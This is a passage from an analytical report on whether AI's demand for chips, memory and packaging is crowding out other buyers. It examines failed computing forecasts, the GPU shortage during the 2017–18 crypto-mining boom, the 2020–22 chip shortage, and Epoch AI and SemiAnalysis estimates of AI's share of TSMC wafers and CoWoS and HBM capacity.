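The delay grows by roughly one year for every tenfold increase in scale. Some of it is physical. Chip-making machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a factory then needs time to install them and raise its yields. Permits can add years in the United States. Builders can move faster when the need is urgent enough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI considers one to two years more typical.

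Lead times matter so much because the entrant keeps growing while suppliers build. Suppose an entrant uses 5% of a pool and doubles its use every year. If a supplier starts upgrading a factory today and finishes in two years, the entrant will by then need 20% of today's pool. If the supplier builds a new factory instead, and that takes four and a half years, the entrant will need 113%. AI's wafer use grows by a factor of roughly 1.85 a year, so it would increase 12- to 22-fold in four to five years, and whoever orders a new factory has to plan for a customer that much larger.

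Suppliers have good reasons to refuse. If the customer's growth stops halfway, they are left with an expensive factory and no buyers, as the fibre companies were with their cables. Epoch AI similarly argues that investors in AI would rather increase spending tenfold and see what it earns before deciding on the next tenfold than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. Longer waits for results therefore slow the growth in spending. Epoch AI estimates that a simple extrapolation of OpenAI's computing reaches a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that lead times delay this to about 2035, but acknowledges that the effect could be half as large.

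Long lead times therefore keep the pool from expanding, but they also slow the entrant itself once it needs new factories and power plants.

### The shortage that wasn't supposed to happen

Unlike the forecasts above, which all predicted too much, *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024) predicted too little. The paper, published by the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank, argued that generative AI was unlikely to end a fifty-year era of cheap and plentiful computing.

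They tried to choose assumptions that would work against their own conclusion. They assumed that by 2028 almost a third of the world's large businesses, and a fifth of its smaller businesses and government bodies, would make substantial use of generative AI. Every employee at these organisations would make several requests a day and have one automated "agentic" task running. Each task would process 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that AI models work with) a day in 2025 and 2 million in 2028. They assumed use would grow by 60% a year, the rate for mobile data traffic, one of the fastest-growing technologies of recent decades. Their assumptions about supply were moderate, with the computing power of AI chips in data centres 57 times as large in 2028 as in 2023. Generative AI would still need only about 34% of that computing power in 2028.

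The five AI developers compared earlier were already using about 38% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025 (range 31% to 51%). They had therefore probably passed, three years early, a level intended as an overestimate for the whole world.

The two percentages cover different activities. Azhar and colleagues modelled only inference, the everyday running of finished models, while the developers' total also includes training and research. That may account for much of the difference. But Azhar and colleagues argued that inference would far exceed the rest, and presented their result as a statement about generative AI as a whole. And the developers' total leaves out everyone else who runs generative AI.

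Supply wasn't the problem, because it grew faster than expected. Azhar and colleagues expected its growth to slow to about 60% a year after 2025, but sales of AI computing have recently been growing by 150% a year. Buyers have absorbed this larger supply. In 2026 Anthropic rented an entire data centre from a rival, which a company would be unlikely to do if there were plenty of unused computing. The current scarcity of chips, memory and power needs to be assessed separately for each.

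The reasoning had a gap that was visible in 2024. A 34% share leaves plenty available only if the other 66% is free, and the model did not estimate how much of it other users would take. In the example at the start of this report, incumbents ran into trouble when the entrant's share was 6%.

Part of the argument has held up better. The price of a given amount of computing has continued to fall. Azhar and colleagues also named electricity as the most likely thing to end the era of cheap computing. Meeting the demand they projected for 2028 with the older Nvidia chips used in their energy estimate would take between 300 and 450 TWh a year. By their figures, all the world's data centres used 300 to 400 TWh in 2024, up from 205 TWh in 2018.

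### "Every exponential becomes an S-curve"

People who have seen many extrapolations fail often object that any exponential will eventually flatten into an S-curve, so there's no need to worry about where it leads.

The premise is true, but the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026; a sigmoid is an S-curve) that it doesn't show when the bend will come. He gives three examples of experts who predicted the bend too soon. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and the rates kept falling. Official forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power, year after year. And in early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted flattening curves to measurements by the organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. The next model released was well above their curve.

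Alexander picked these cases because they are embarrassing, so they aren't evidence of how often such predictions fail. Internet traffic and Bitcoin are equally good examples of the opposite, since their growth slowed almost as soon as people started quoting it. Forecasts that assume an S-curve can fail too. The IEA criticises a 2018 paper by Mora and colleagues, who assumed that Bitcoin would spread like other widely adopted technologies and concluded that it could push global warming past 2°C within three decades. Mining's electricity use doesn't depend on the number of transactions, so even a reasonable adoption curve gave a bad forecast of energy use.

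As Alexander says, the best way to predict when growth will slow is to understand what produces it. Epidemiologists, for example, can estimate when an epidemic will run short of people to infect. When nobody understands the process, he suggests using Lindy's law, which assumes a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Dating AI's current boom from 2019, he estimates it will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

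The 22% comes from a simple formula:

chance that a trend lasts another t years = years so far ÷ (years so far + t)

If a trend has lasted seven years and its median remaining time is also seven years, the chance that it lasts two more is 7/9, or 78%. The average remaining time is then infinite. If seven years is the average instead, the 7/9 must be squared, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%. Alexander uses both "median" and "average", and says he doesn't know whether this kind of distribution suits AI.

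The formula is rough, but it would have helped in 2017. Bitcoin's rapid growth had lasted perhaps eleven months and needed to last another 29. The formula puts the chance of that at about one in four, without taking money into account. It also agrees with the earlier rule of thumb that a forecast shouldn't cover a longer period than the data behind it.

The same formula shows when the S-curve objection is worth making. Suppose an entrant's ratio to the incumbents has doubled every year for seven years, and its marginal threshold is 10%. From a share of 0.1%, it needs nearly seven more years of the same growth to reach the threshold, and the odds that it will get there are about even. From 5%, it needs only one more year, and the odds are seven to one in its favour. The objection that growth will eventually flatten is useful only if it comes with a reason why the entrant will stop below 10%.

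### What the failures have in common

Each of these forecasters projected one quantity years ahead and overlooked others that had to change with it. Huber and Mills's forecast required a grid that grew twice as fast as the one they described. The forecasts in the Bitcoin headlines required more than a trillion dollars a year from a business that earned about three billion. The forecast by Azhar and colleagues required the rest of the world to leave two thirds of its AI chips available.

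Anyone could have worked out these requirements on the day of publication, mostly from figures in the same article, so they are a better warning than the outcomes, which took years to arrive. It takes a few minutes to write down the entrant's spending, the size of the pool and the amount left for everyone else that the forecast implies at the crossover date.

The forecasters also tended to measure a substitute for the resource that was easier to count. They used websites in place of servers, traffic in place of electricity, and everyday use of AI in place of all AI computing. Some forecasts were too high and others too low, so past exaggerated forecasts about computers and electricity don't justify cutting the next one by a fixed percentage.

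## Signs that a threshold has been reached

A calculated date for the marginal threshold depends on estimated shares and growth rates, and the forecasts above show how wrong those can be. Markets offer a separate check. If an entrant really is using up a pool, five signs should appear, in roughly this order:

| Sign | Where to look | Delay | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant takes most of the pool's yearly growth | Sales or capacity, split by type of user | A full year of data, plus time to publish | Incumbents don't want any more |
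| Prices rise for all users, including those with no connection to the entrant | Spot prices (for immediate delivery), then contract prices | Days for spot prices, until renewal for contracts | Industry boom, accident, dearer inputs |
| Incumbents use less in absolute terms | Their purchases, output and stocks | A quarter or two, longer while stocks last | Recession, a move to another grade |
| Suppliers give the entrant priority by contract | Long-term agreements, prepayments, reduced deliveries to others | Until a company discloses it | Ordinary terms for a big customer |
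| Investment in supply jumps | Suppliers' capital spending | Several quarters to decide, years to add output | Subsidies, industry boom |

The first sign gives little warning when the statistics are yearly. In the earlier example, the pool grows by 10% a year and the entrant doubles. Once the entrant has a 5% share, it takes half of the next twelve months' growth, and the incumbents' use peaks about 20 months after the start of that period. Yearly statistics show the entrant's half only when the twelve months are over, which leaves about eight months before the peak, minus the time it takes to publish the figures.

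Prices usually move before those statistics come out, so an analyst will often see the second sign before the first. Prices in power capacity auctions can rise before a shortage arrives, because these auctions set prices for future years. A price rise limited to the products the entrant buys is weak evidence, because those products may simply have improved. The evidence is stronger when unrelated users also have to pay more.

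Stockpiles can hide the third sign. A company that runs its stockpile down from 40 days' supply to 5 can buy almost 10% less over a year and still use as much as before.

### Graphics cards in the cryptocurrency boom

Bitcoin miners had given up graphics cards years earlier, but in 2017 people could still mine Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, on the cards that gamers bought. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Ethereum Effect* (2018), Ethereum's price peaked at about $400 in June 2017, fell to about $150 in July, then reached $1,389 in January 2018. Each peak brought a shortage of cards. During the first shortage, some cards doubled in price and popular models were nearly impossible to find for more than a month. The second shortage affected every class of card.

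TechSpot (2018) recorded typical retail prices during the second shortage:

| Card | List price | November 2017 | January 2018 | July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1060 6GB | $250 | $310 | $530 | $300 |
| GTX 1070 | $380 | $470 | $890 | $440 |
| RX 570 | $170 | $250 | $540 | $280 |
| GTX 1050 Ti | $140 | $160 | $190 | $190 |
| RX 550 | $80 | $100 | $120 | $130 |

Cryptocurrency mining was one of several suggested causes of high GPU prices. TechSpot's *Why Building a Gaming PC Right Now Is a Bad Idea* (2018) also blamed higher memory prices and an influx of Chinese gamers. PC Gamer's *Why crypto mining wasn't the only culprit for wild GPU prices* (2018) raised the possibility that memory makers were fixing prices. The New York Times' *Why A.I. and Cryptocurrency Are Making One Type of Computer Chip Scarce* (2018) reported that AI companies wanted the same chips.

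The table helps separate the effect of mining on prices from the effect of memory costs. The first three cards were popular with miners. Their prices rose by 71% to 116% between November and January, and by July were within about 12% of their November levels. The last two were cheap cards that miners mostly ignored. Their prices rose by only about 20%, but were still at least that far above their November levels in July, after the miners had left. TechSpot attributes this to memory, which makes up a larger part of the cost of a cheap card. It had expected memory to add only $5 to $20 to the price of a mid-range card, but the GTX 1060 rose by $220. Mining therefore explains most of the increase for mid-range cards, although a simultaneous drop in Chinese demand may have helped bring prices down.

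Miners did this with a small share of the graphics board market. Robert Dow of the market research firm Jon Peddie Research reports that they bought over 3 million boards in 2017 (*GPU market declined seasonally in Q4; cryptocurrency provides smaller offset*), or about 6% of a total market of 52 million (*Jon Peddie Research releases update to the Q2, 2018 add-in board report*). The firm's president, Peddie (2018), gave a lower figure of 2.23 million, or about 4%, in *Crypto-Mining's Impact on PC Sales*.

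Miners' share of boards was probably higher at the peak. Dow reports that shipments fell 22% in the second quarter of 2018, compared with a ten-year average fall of 9% for that quarter. If every miner stopped buying and everyone else bought as usual, miners had bought about 14% of the boards in the first quarter. That estimate is probably too high, because sellers were also overstocked by then.

The evidence on the fourth sign counted against a threshold. Game Informer's *Nvidia Pleads With Retailers To Put Gamers First In Cryptocurrency Mining Pricing* (2018) reports that Nvidia asked retailers to favour gamers, and Peddie says that some sellers refused to supply known miners. He also thought that distributors and shops were keeping most of the extra money, so little of it reached the companies that could have added supply. TechSpot argued that nobody would spend billions on a factory, and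 wait years for it, to meet what looked like temporary demand.

Mining on consumer cards stopped being very profitable around the middle of March 2018. Rai and Nellis report that Nvidia's sales to miners then fell from $289 million to $18 million in a single quarter, though the company had forecast $100 million. Card prices were close to normal by July, about six months after their peak.

A glut followed. SiliconANGLE (2018) reports that makers of gaming machines had over-ordered to be sure of getting enough cards, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Q3 FY 2019 Results* says that vendors had overstocked to keep up with the boom. Kelleher's *Nvidia’s Stock Plunges as Much as 19% as ‘Crypto Hangover’ Weighs on* (2018) reports that in November Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue 20% below what analysts expected. Nvidia also planned to suspend production of some parts, according to Electronic Design's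 *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips*.

Outsiders had little chance of seeing the first sign in the sales figures, because Nvidia reported many sales to miners under gaming. The US securities regulator (SEC, 2022) found that Nvidia had failed to disclose how much mining contributed to the growth of its gaming business in two quarters of its 2018 fiscal year. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

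### The general chip shortage of 2020–22

The second shortage had several causes rather than a single entrant. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* attributes it to the pandemic, which raised demand for electronics, and to factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and shutdowns. The median demand buyers reported was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, or only about 8% a year. Chip factories ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. Buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days' supply to less than 5, and car makers had to halt production.

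Delivery times show the course of this shortage more clearly than prices do. fDi Intelligence (2022) gives figures from Susquehanna, a financial firm that tracks the average wait between ordering a chip and receiving it. The wait rose from 13.6 weeks in May 2020 to 27.1 in May 2022, then fell to 25.5 by October. (The article gives them in days, but Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Fall by a Day as Companies See Some Relief* confirms that the unit is weeks.) Prices were still rising in mid-2022, though Susquehanna's analyst Christopher Rolland saw signs that the increases were slowing.

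SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) reports that the wait for chips was about 23 weeks by March 2023. The true figure may have been lower, because distributors were reluctant to quote shorter waits in case customers cancelled their orders. Quoted waits can therefore lag at the end of a shortage.

Investment also jumped. The U.S. Department of Commerce cites an industry forecast of almost $150 billion in capital spending for 2021, compared with a previous annual high of no more than $115 billion. Most of the capacity this paid for arrived too late to ease the shortage. Rolland told fDi Intelligence that waits had shortened mainly because demand fell, and customers had also built up stocks. By late 2022, parts of the consumer electronics business had a severe oversupply of chips, while demand from electric vehicle makers remained high.

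Prices rose, some incumbents cut production and investment hit a record, all without an entrant. Incumbent buyers even made special arrangements with suppliers, as Ford did when it formed a partnership with the chip maker GlobalFoundries. Only the first sign was missing. It is slow and hard to measure, but the other four can't replace it.

### Telling the rival explanations apart

The most common alternative explanation is an ordinary industry cycle. High prices lead chip makers to build factories, many open at about the same time, and prices fall. Most users grow together in the boom, so their shares barely change. An entrant that is taking over keeps gaining share through the slump.

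A slump can look like displacement, though, because incumbents buy less and the entrant's share rises. If incumbents use less while prices and waits are rising, somebody has outbid them or supply has shrunk. If prices and waits are falling, as they were for phone and PC makers in late 2022, the incumbents probably want less. The length of a shortage is a poor guide to whether displacement has occurred, since waits lengthened for two years with no entrant, and the miners' much sharper price spike lasted about six months.

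**Double ordering and hoarding** make a shortage look larger than it is. Suppose buyers need 100 units a month and suppliers can make 95, enough to fill 95% of each order. If every buyer orders 20% extra to be safe, suppliers can fill only 79% of each order, which gives buyers a reason to order still more. The real gap is still five units, and the extra orders disappear as soon as supply improves.

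Hoarding also adds real purchases. If all buyers raise their stocks from 40 days' use to 60 over a year, they buy 5.5% more than they use, about as much as miners added to the demand for graphics boards in 2017. In Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022), Rolland pointed to over-ordering and growing inventories while parts of the market were still short of chips. Analysts can check for over-ordering and hoarding by comparing orders with deliveries, and deliveries with the number of finished products sold or machines switched on. The entrant needs the same check because it has as much reason to hoard as any other buyer.

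After a supply accident, the pool's total output should fall or stop growing, whereas an entrant can cause a shortage while output is still rising. Low stocks make accidents worse. The U.S. Department of Commerce notes that a shutdown of two or three weeks overseas can close an American factory that holds only three to five days' supply. But accidents can't fully explain the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021, because chip factories were running at over 90% of capacity.

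Users can also spread a shortage to products the entrant never buys by switching to a different grade of a resource. When mid-range graphics cards became too expensive, for example, Tom's Hardware suggested that gamers consider a processor with built-in graphics. Suppliers can have the same effect by changing what they make. When memory makers shift production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, as they did before the memory shortage of 2026, the supply of ordinary memory shrinks, although AI companies may have bought none of it.

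An incumbent's upgrade can be mistaken for displacement. If phone makers move from 5-nanometre chips to 3-nanometre ones, their use of the older node falls even though no other buyer has displaced them. Adding neighbouring grades together shows that their use has only moved from one grade to another. Knowing which grades are scarcest also helps identify the cause of a shortage. In 2021 they included microcontrollers made on 40- to 250-nanometre processes, far older than anything used for leading AI processors, so AI was unlikely to be the cause.

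### Three verdicts

The sections on chips, memory, electricity and human work use these three verdicts:

| Verdict | Definition | Evidence that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reached | The entrant's yearly increase is smaller than the pool's | The entrant's increase matches or exceeds the pool's over four quarters, after allowing for stockpiling |
| Reached at the margin | The entrant absorbs the pool's growth: its yearly increase is at least as large as the pool's | Incumbents' total use grows again for a year, or the entrant's purchases turn out to be sitting in storage |
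| Reached in share | The entrant holds more than half of the pool, and incumbents use less than they did at their peak | The entrant's share falls below half, or incumbents regain their earlier peak |

Under these definitions, even an entrant with 60% of a pool is classified as "not reached" if the incumbents are still growing, because the incumbents as a group haven't lost anything.

The verdicts are based on quantities and do not establish the cause. For example, on-premise data centre capacity stayed flat for years while other operators added nearly all the new capacity. This counts as "reached at the margin", even though many companies had chosen to move their work elsewhere. To call a shift displacement, an analyst also needs evidence that incumbents wanted more of the resource than they got, such as rising prices, longer waits or cancelled products.

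The general chip shortage is classed as "not reached" because it had no entrant to test. Mining was probably at the margin by early 2018. Dow reports that board shipments grew by 2% in the year to the second quarter, or about a million boards a year at the 2017 level. Miners bought around 3 million boards in 2017, so a rise of a third in their purchases would have absorbed all of that growth. Miners stopped buying within months, but the classification would not have changed until everyone else's purchases had grown for a full year.

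## Advanced chips and packaging

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of the logic dies made on 3- to 5-nanometre nodes. An AI chip needs all three, so packaging and memory limited production that year.

In March 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures don't belong in the same series as the 12% figure, although combining them would make the shift in share look sudden.

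### How Epoch AI counted the wafers

Chip designers don't publish their wafer orders, so Epoch AI infers from company revenue how many chips of each type the four designers sold each quarter, then dates those chips to the earlier weeks when factories were making their parts. It also adds chips that factories had made but nobody had yet bought. These include 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that US export rules left unsold in April 2025, and about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly still held at the end of the year.

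The number of chips then has to become a number of wafers:

wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, with a die yield (the fraction that work) of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%. A million single-die chips would then need about 25,000 wafers. Similar calculations give the packaging capacity and memory that the chips used. Dividing the amount of each resource used by its world supply gives AI's share.

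Few of these inputs are known exactly. For example, Epoch AI estimates die yields on advanced nodes at 50% to 85%. It therefore runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI publishes the median result.

Epoch AI's detailed methodology gives shares of 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic, which differ slightly from its headline figures. For logic, most of the gap comes from timing. The headline version assumes that factories make the dies 16 weeks before a chip is sold, so it divides by the output of an earlier period, about 3.4 million wafers. The detailed version assumes ten weeks and divides by the 3.8 million wafers of calendar 2025. Both shares equal roughly 400,000 wafers.

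The estimate has several weak points:

- Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so a wrong guess about prices or product mix carries through to every share.
- TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures, several of them from the trade site SemiWiki, so the close match with SemiWiki's own shares for AMD and Google is less reassuring than it looks.
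- JP Morgan puts the CoWoS wafers behind Google's chips in 2025 at 96,000, against Epoch AI's 81,000, although its figure may include other companies' chips.
- The count leaves out other AI chip designers and all the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centres.

The last omission matters most here. It makes 10% to 12% a low estimate of AI's use of advanced wafers and is one reason SemiAnalysis's numbers are so much higher.

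### Growing inside an existing industry

Steve Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, explains that AI could grow so quickly at first because it could use existing chip manufacturing capacity. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the chip industry was already enormous and used to surges in demand. It made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and these were easy to adapt to training language models. Factories could also switch from one chip design to another.

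The wafer figures fit this account well. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre output in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that they used about 7% of world output in 2024. In 2025 supply grew by 1.3 million wafers. The four designers more than doubled their wafer use that year, but this took only about 200,000 of the additional wafers. Makers of phones, PCs and other products got the other 85% of the increase, so they had little reason to notice AI's growing demand.

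Newman also claims that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, over about three and a half years. That would require growth of about 7 times a year. At Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 times a year, capacity would have grown 65-fold over the same period, or 140-fold at the top of its range. A count that starts when the data include hardly any AI chips will exaggerate growth. That may have happened here, though the argument doesn't depend on the figure.

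More seriously, the slack was in wafers, and there was very little CoWoS capacity to divert from other products. TSMC could package only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. It had to build more capacity, reaching 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter, before expansion lowered their share to about 85%.

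### The 3-nanometre forecast

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argue that the main shortage has since moved from packaging to wafers. Until 2026, N3 was mostly used for phone and PC chips, such as Apple's iPhone and Mac processors. Then nearly every major AI chip moved to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia moved from a 5-nanometre-class process for Blackwell to N3 for Rubin, and Google, Amazon and Meta made similar moves with their latest chips. Nvidia's new Vera processor and many networking chips also use N3.

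They forecast that phones and PC processors will take most of the 40% of N3 output not used for AI in 2026, but only 14% of N3 output in 2027. They expect that TSMC won't be able to fully meet demand for two years, because it has run out of cleanroom space and must construct buildings before it can install more machines. Until then, one customer can get more wafers only if another gets fewer.

SemiAnalysis sells the foundry, accelerator and memory models behind these numbers, and the article partly advertises them. The forecast may still be right, and the firm's count of N3 wafers for 2025 is close to Epoch AI's. But readers without a subscription can't rerun the calculation, and a firm that sells analysis of shortages has no reason to understate them.

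### How much is growth and how much is migration

If the two sources formed one series, the ratio of AI's use to everyone else's would rise more than tenfold between 2025 and 2026, after rising by about 45% the year before. AI's demand for chips did not change that abruptly.

Epoch AI's total covers all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, while SemiAnalysis's covers only N3. Neither source gives the comparable figure for 2025, the share of N3 wafers that went into AI chips, but Epoch AI's figures set an upper limit on it. Nvidia, whose AI chips used 5-nanometre-class processes, accounted for 7.4 percentage points of AI's 10% share of logic. The other three designers together used about 100,000 wafers. If all of those had been N3, AI would have used 7% of N3 supply. Some were not, so the actual share was lower.

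If AI's demand hadn't grown but the designers had moved every chip to N3, AI's roughly 380,000 wafers would have been 27% of the 2025 N3 supply. The move to a smaller supply would by itself have raised AI's share at least fourfold.

The table below is a rough attempt to separate the two effects. Its 2026 figures are based on two assumptions. The first is that TSMC makes N3 wafers all year at the rate SemiAnalysis estimated for the end of 2025, for a total of 1.54 million. The second is that Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expect to outsell Rubin in 2026, uses as many 5-nanometre wafers that year as all of Nvidia's AI chips did in 2025.

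| | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's wafers on both nodes | 0.38 million | 1.2 million | 3.1 times |
| Fraction of them on N3 | at most 26% | 76% | at least 2.9 times |
| AI's N3 wafers | at most 0.10 million | 0.9 million | at least 9 times |

AI's use of N3 rises at least ninefold, and migration accounts for about half of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Part of the other half comes from a difference in definitions, because SemiAnalysis counts host processors and networking chips that Epoch AI leaves out. If AI accelerators alone grew by a factor of about 2.2 in 2026, as they did in 2025, the wider definition and any forecast errors would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.4.

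The jump from 60% to 86% in 2027 has a different cause. The incumbents, phone and PC makers, are using fewer N3 wafers. Suppose N3 output grows by 25% in 2027. To reach 86%, AI's N3 use would have to grow about 1.8 times, close to the 1.85 estimated earlier from the growth of computing. If the incumbents kept all the N3 wafers they had in 2026, AI could take the entire increase in output and still reach only 67%. The other 19 points come from wafers that the incumbents stop using.

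Many of them will stop using N3 by choice, because phone makers routinely move to the newest node, which is now N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre family. Chiam and colleagues attribute part of the shift to these existing plans, although they think the shortage is hastening it. TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, with demand from both phones and AI, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). A phone maker that gives up N3 wafers but gets as many N2 wafers hasn't been displaced, so AI's share of N3 alone can't show whether AI is displacing phone makers.

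### What TSMC's 2026 results add

TSMC doesn't publish AI's share of its wafers. Its closest category is high-performance computing (HPC), which Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes is broader than AI. Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*, a Turkish report on the same results, gives the shares of revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and a year earlier. Multiplying them by total revenue, which TSMC (2025) put at $33.1 billion for the earlier quarter, gives these amounts:

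| TSMC's quarterly revenue | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $18.9 billion | $31.8 billion | +68% |
| Smartphones | $9.9 billion | $9.8 billion | −1% |
| Everything else | $4.3 billion | $5.1 billion | +19% |
| Total | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion | +41% |

HPC accounted for about 95% of TSMC's revenue growth, while phone revenue was flat within rounding. Phones probably used slightly fewer wafers, since new N2 wafers cost more than the ones they replace. But revenue overstates the shift towards AI, because HPC includes PC processors and probably most of TSMC's packaging income.

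The results also show that the extra capacity is going to N3. Assuming wafers still bring in about 85% of TSMC's revenue, as they did at the end of 2025, N3 revenue roughly doubled in the year to the third quarter, from $6.6 billion to about $13 billion, while 5-nanometre revenue barely changed. At constant prices, N3 output for 2026 would be above 2 million wafers, compared with the 1.54 million assumed in the table. Higher prices probably explain some of the difference.

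Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026. If N3 wafers sold for $20,000 each, they made up about 15% of that total. If 60% of N3 wafers went to AI, those wafers were only about 9% of everything TSMC shipped, so the share depends heavily on which total is used.

Several of the usual signs of a threshold are present. S&P Global (2026) puts TSMC's factory utilisation at 96.6% in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026); analysts had expected $53.6 billion. It is also adding three N3 factories and converting 5-nanometre machines to N3, which breaks with its usual practice. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the call, chief executive C.C.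 Wei said in October that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target.

An ordinary boom doesn't explain this well. TSMC said in July that demand for older nodes was weak outside a few areas such as power management and image sensors. In 2021, by contrast, chips from older nodes were among the scarcest.

The expected price signal is missing, though. S&P Global reports that average wafer prices in the second quarter were below expectations. TSMC seems to ration wafers more by allocation than by price, and Chiam and colleagues say that AI customers are getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. AI customers could afford to pay more if wafers were auctioned. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' chip components cost $52 billion in 2025, of which logic made up $7 billion, so doubling wafer prices would have raised the total by only 13%.

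It is harder to show that phone makers wanted wafers and couldn't get them. TSMC blames weak consumer demand on rising component prices and the economy. Chiam and colleagues attribute much of the pressure on phones to memory prices, and expect phone makers to cut their orders as sales fall. They estimate that phones will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and that a quarter of these would be enough to make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's chips. If phone makers give up those wafers, AI chips will have gained them partly because demand from AI made memory too expensive for phones, without AI companies outbidding anyone for logic wafers.

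### A verdict for each component

In 2025, AI was far below the marginal threshold for 3- to 5-nanometre wafers as a whole. World supply grew by 53% and the four designers' use grew by about 116%, so the threshold was a share of 46% (53 ÷ 116). The designers' starting share was 7%.

In 2026, AI's 1.2 million wafers in the earlier table, which include host processors and networking chips, would be roughly a quarter of all wafers at 5 nanometres and below. TSMC's revenue from these nodes was about 57% higher in the third quarter than a year before, but part of that increase reflects the high price of N2 wafers, so the number of wafers perhaps grew by 40%. If supply keeps growing at that rate and AI's use grows by 85% a year, the threshold is 47%, which AI would reach in late 2028 or 2029. If supply grew by only 20% a year, the threshold would fall to 24%, and AI would already have reached it.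 The result therefore depends more on how long TSMC can keep expanding at this pace than on AI's growth.

If SemiAnalysis is right, N3 alone has passed the threshold, and its verdict is "reached in share". AI's use rises by at least 800,000 wafers in 2026 while output rises by about 350,000, so the incumbents' use falls by around 40%. Even if output reached 2.3 million wafers, their use would still fall by about a fifth. Only part of the fall is displacement, because phone makers are moving to N2.

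Under these definitions, CoWoS oddly counts as "not reached", even though AI uses nearly all of it and almost no incumbents are left to displace. Epoch AI's figures imply that capacity grew by about 295,000 wafers, from about 350,000 in 2024 to 645,000 in 2025. Nvidia, AMD and Google alone used 287,000 in 2024, and all four designers used about 560,000 in 2025, so the four designers' use grew by at most 273,000, less than capacity did. Some of the 13% of 2025 capacity not assigned to the four is probably idle or used for other companies' AI chips.

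HBM passes the test. The four designers' use rose by about $20 billion in 2025 while the market grew by $17 billion, so everyone else's use fell, from about $6 billion to $3.5 billion. But US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, who had been stockpiling HBM for their own AI chips, so some of the apparent displacement was one group of AI companies replacing another.

| Pool | AI's share | AI's yearly increase | Pool's yearly increase | Verdict |
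|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm wafers, 2025 | 10% | 0.2 million | 1.3 million | Not reached |
| N3 wafers, 2026 (forecast) | just under 60% | at least 0.8 million | about 0.35 million | Reached in share |
| CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 87% | at most 0.27 million | 0.29 million | Not reached, but few incumbents |
| HBM by value, 2025 | 90% | $20 billion | $17 billion | Reached in share |

### After the slack runs out

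Some forecasters, including Vladimir Nesov, conclude that the growth of AI computing will slow sharply around the end of the decade, partly because spending can't multiply forever. Limits on wafer supply also suggest a slowdown around then. If AI uses a quarter of the wafers made on the newest nodes in 2026, and its use grows by 85% a year while supply grows by 20% to 40%, it would need the entire supply between 2029 and 2031.

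After that, the yearly growth of AI computing would be the growth in wafer supply multiplied by Dean's factor of 1.35 for better chips:

| Yearly growth in wafer supply | Yearly growth in AI computing | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.4 times | 23 months |
| 20% | 1.6 times | 17 months |
| 40% | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| 85% | 2.5 times | 9 months |

Sustaining today's growth, shown in the bottom row, would require TSMC and its rivals to expand output of advanced wafers more than twentyfold in five years. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* guesses that chip sales will grow by 15% to 25% a year through 2035, and says the industry has learned from experience to expect 6% to 9%. The forecast depends partly on rising prices, so wafer output would grow more slowly than sales.

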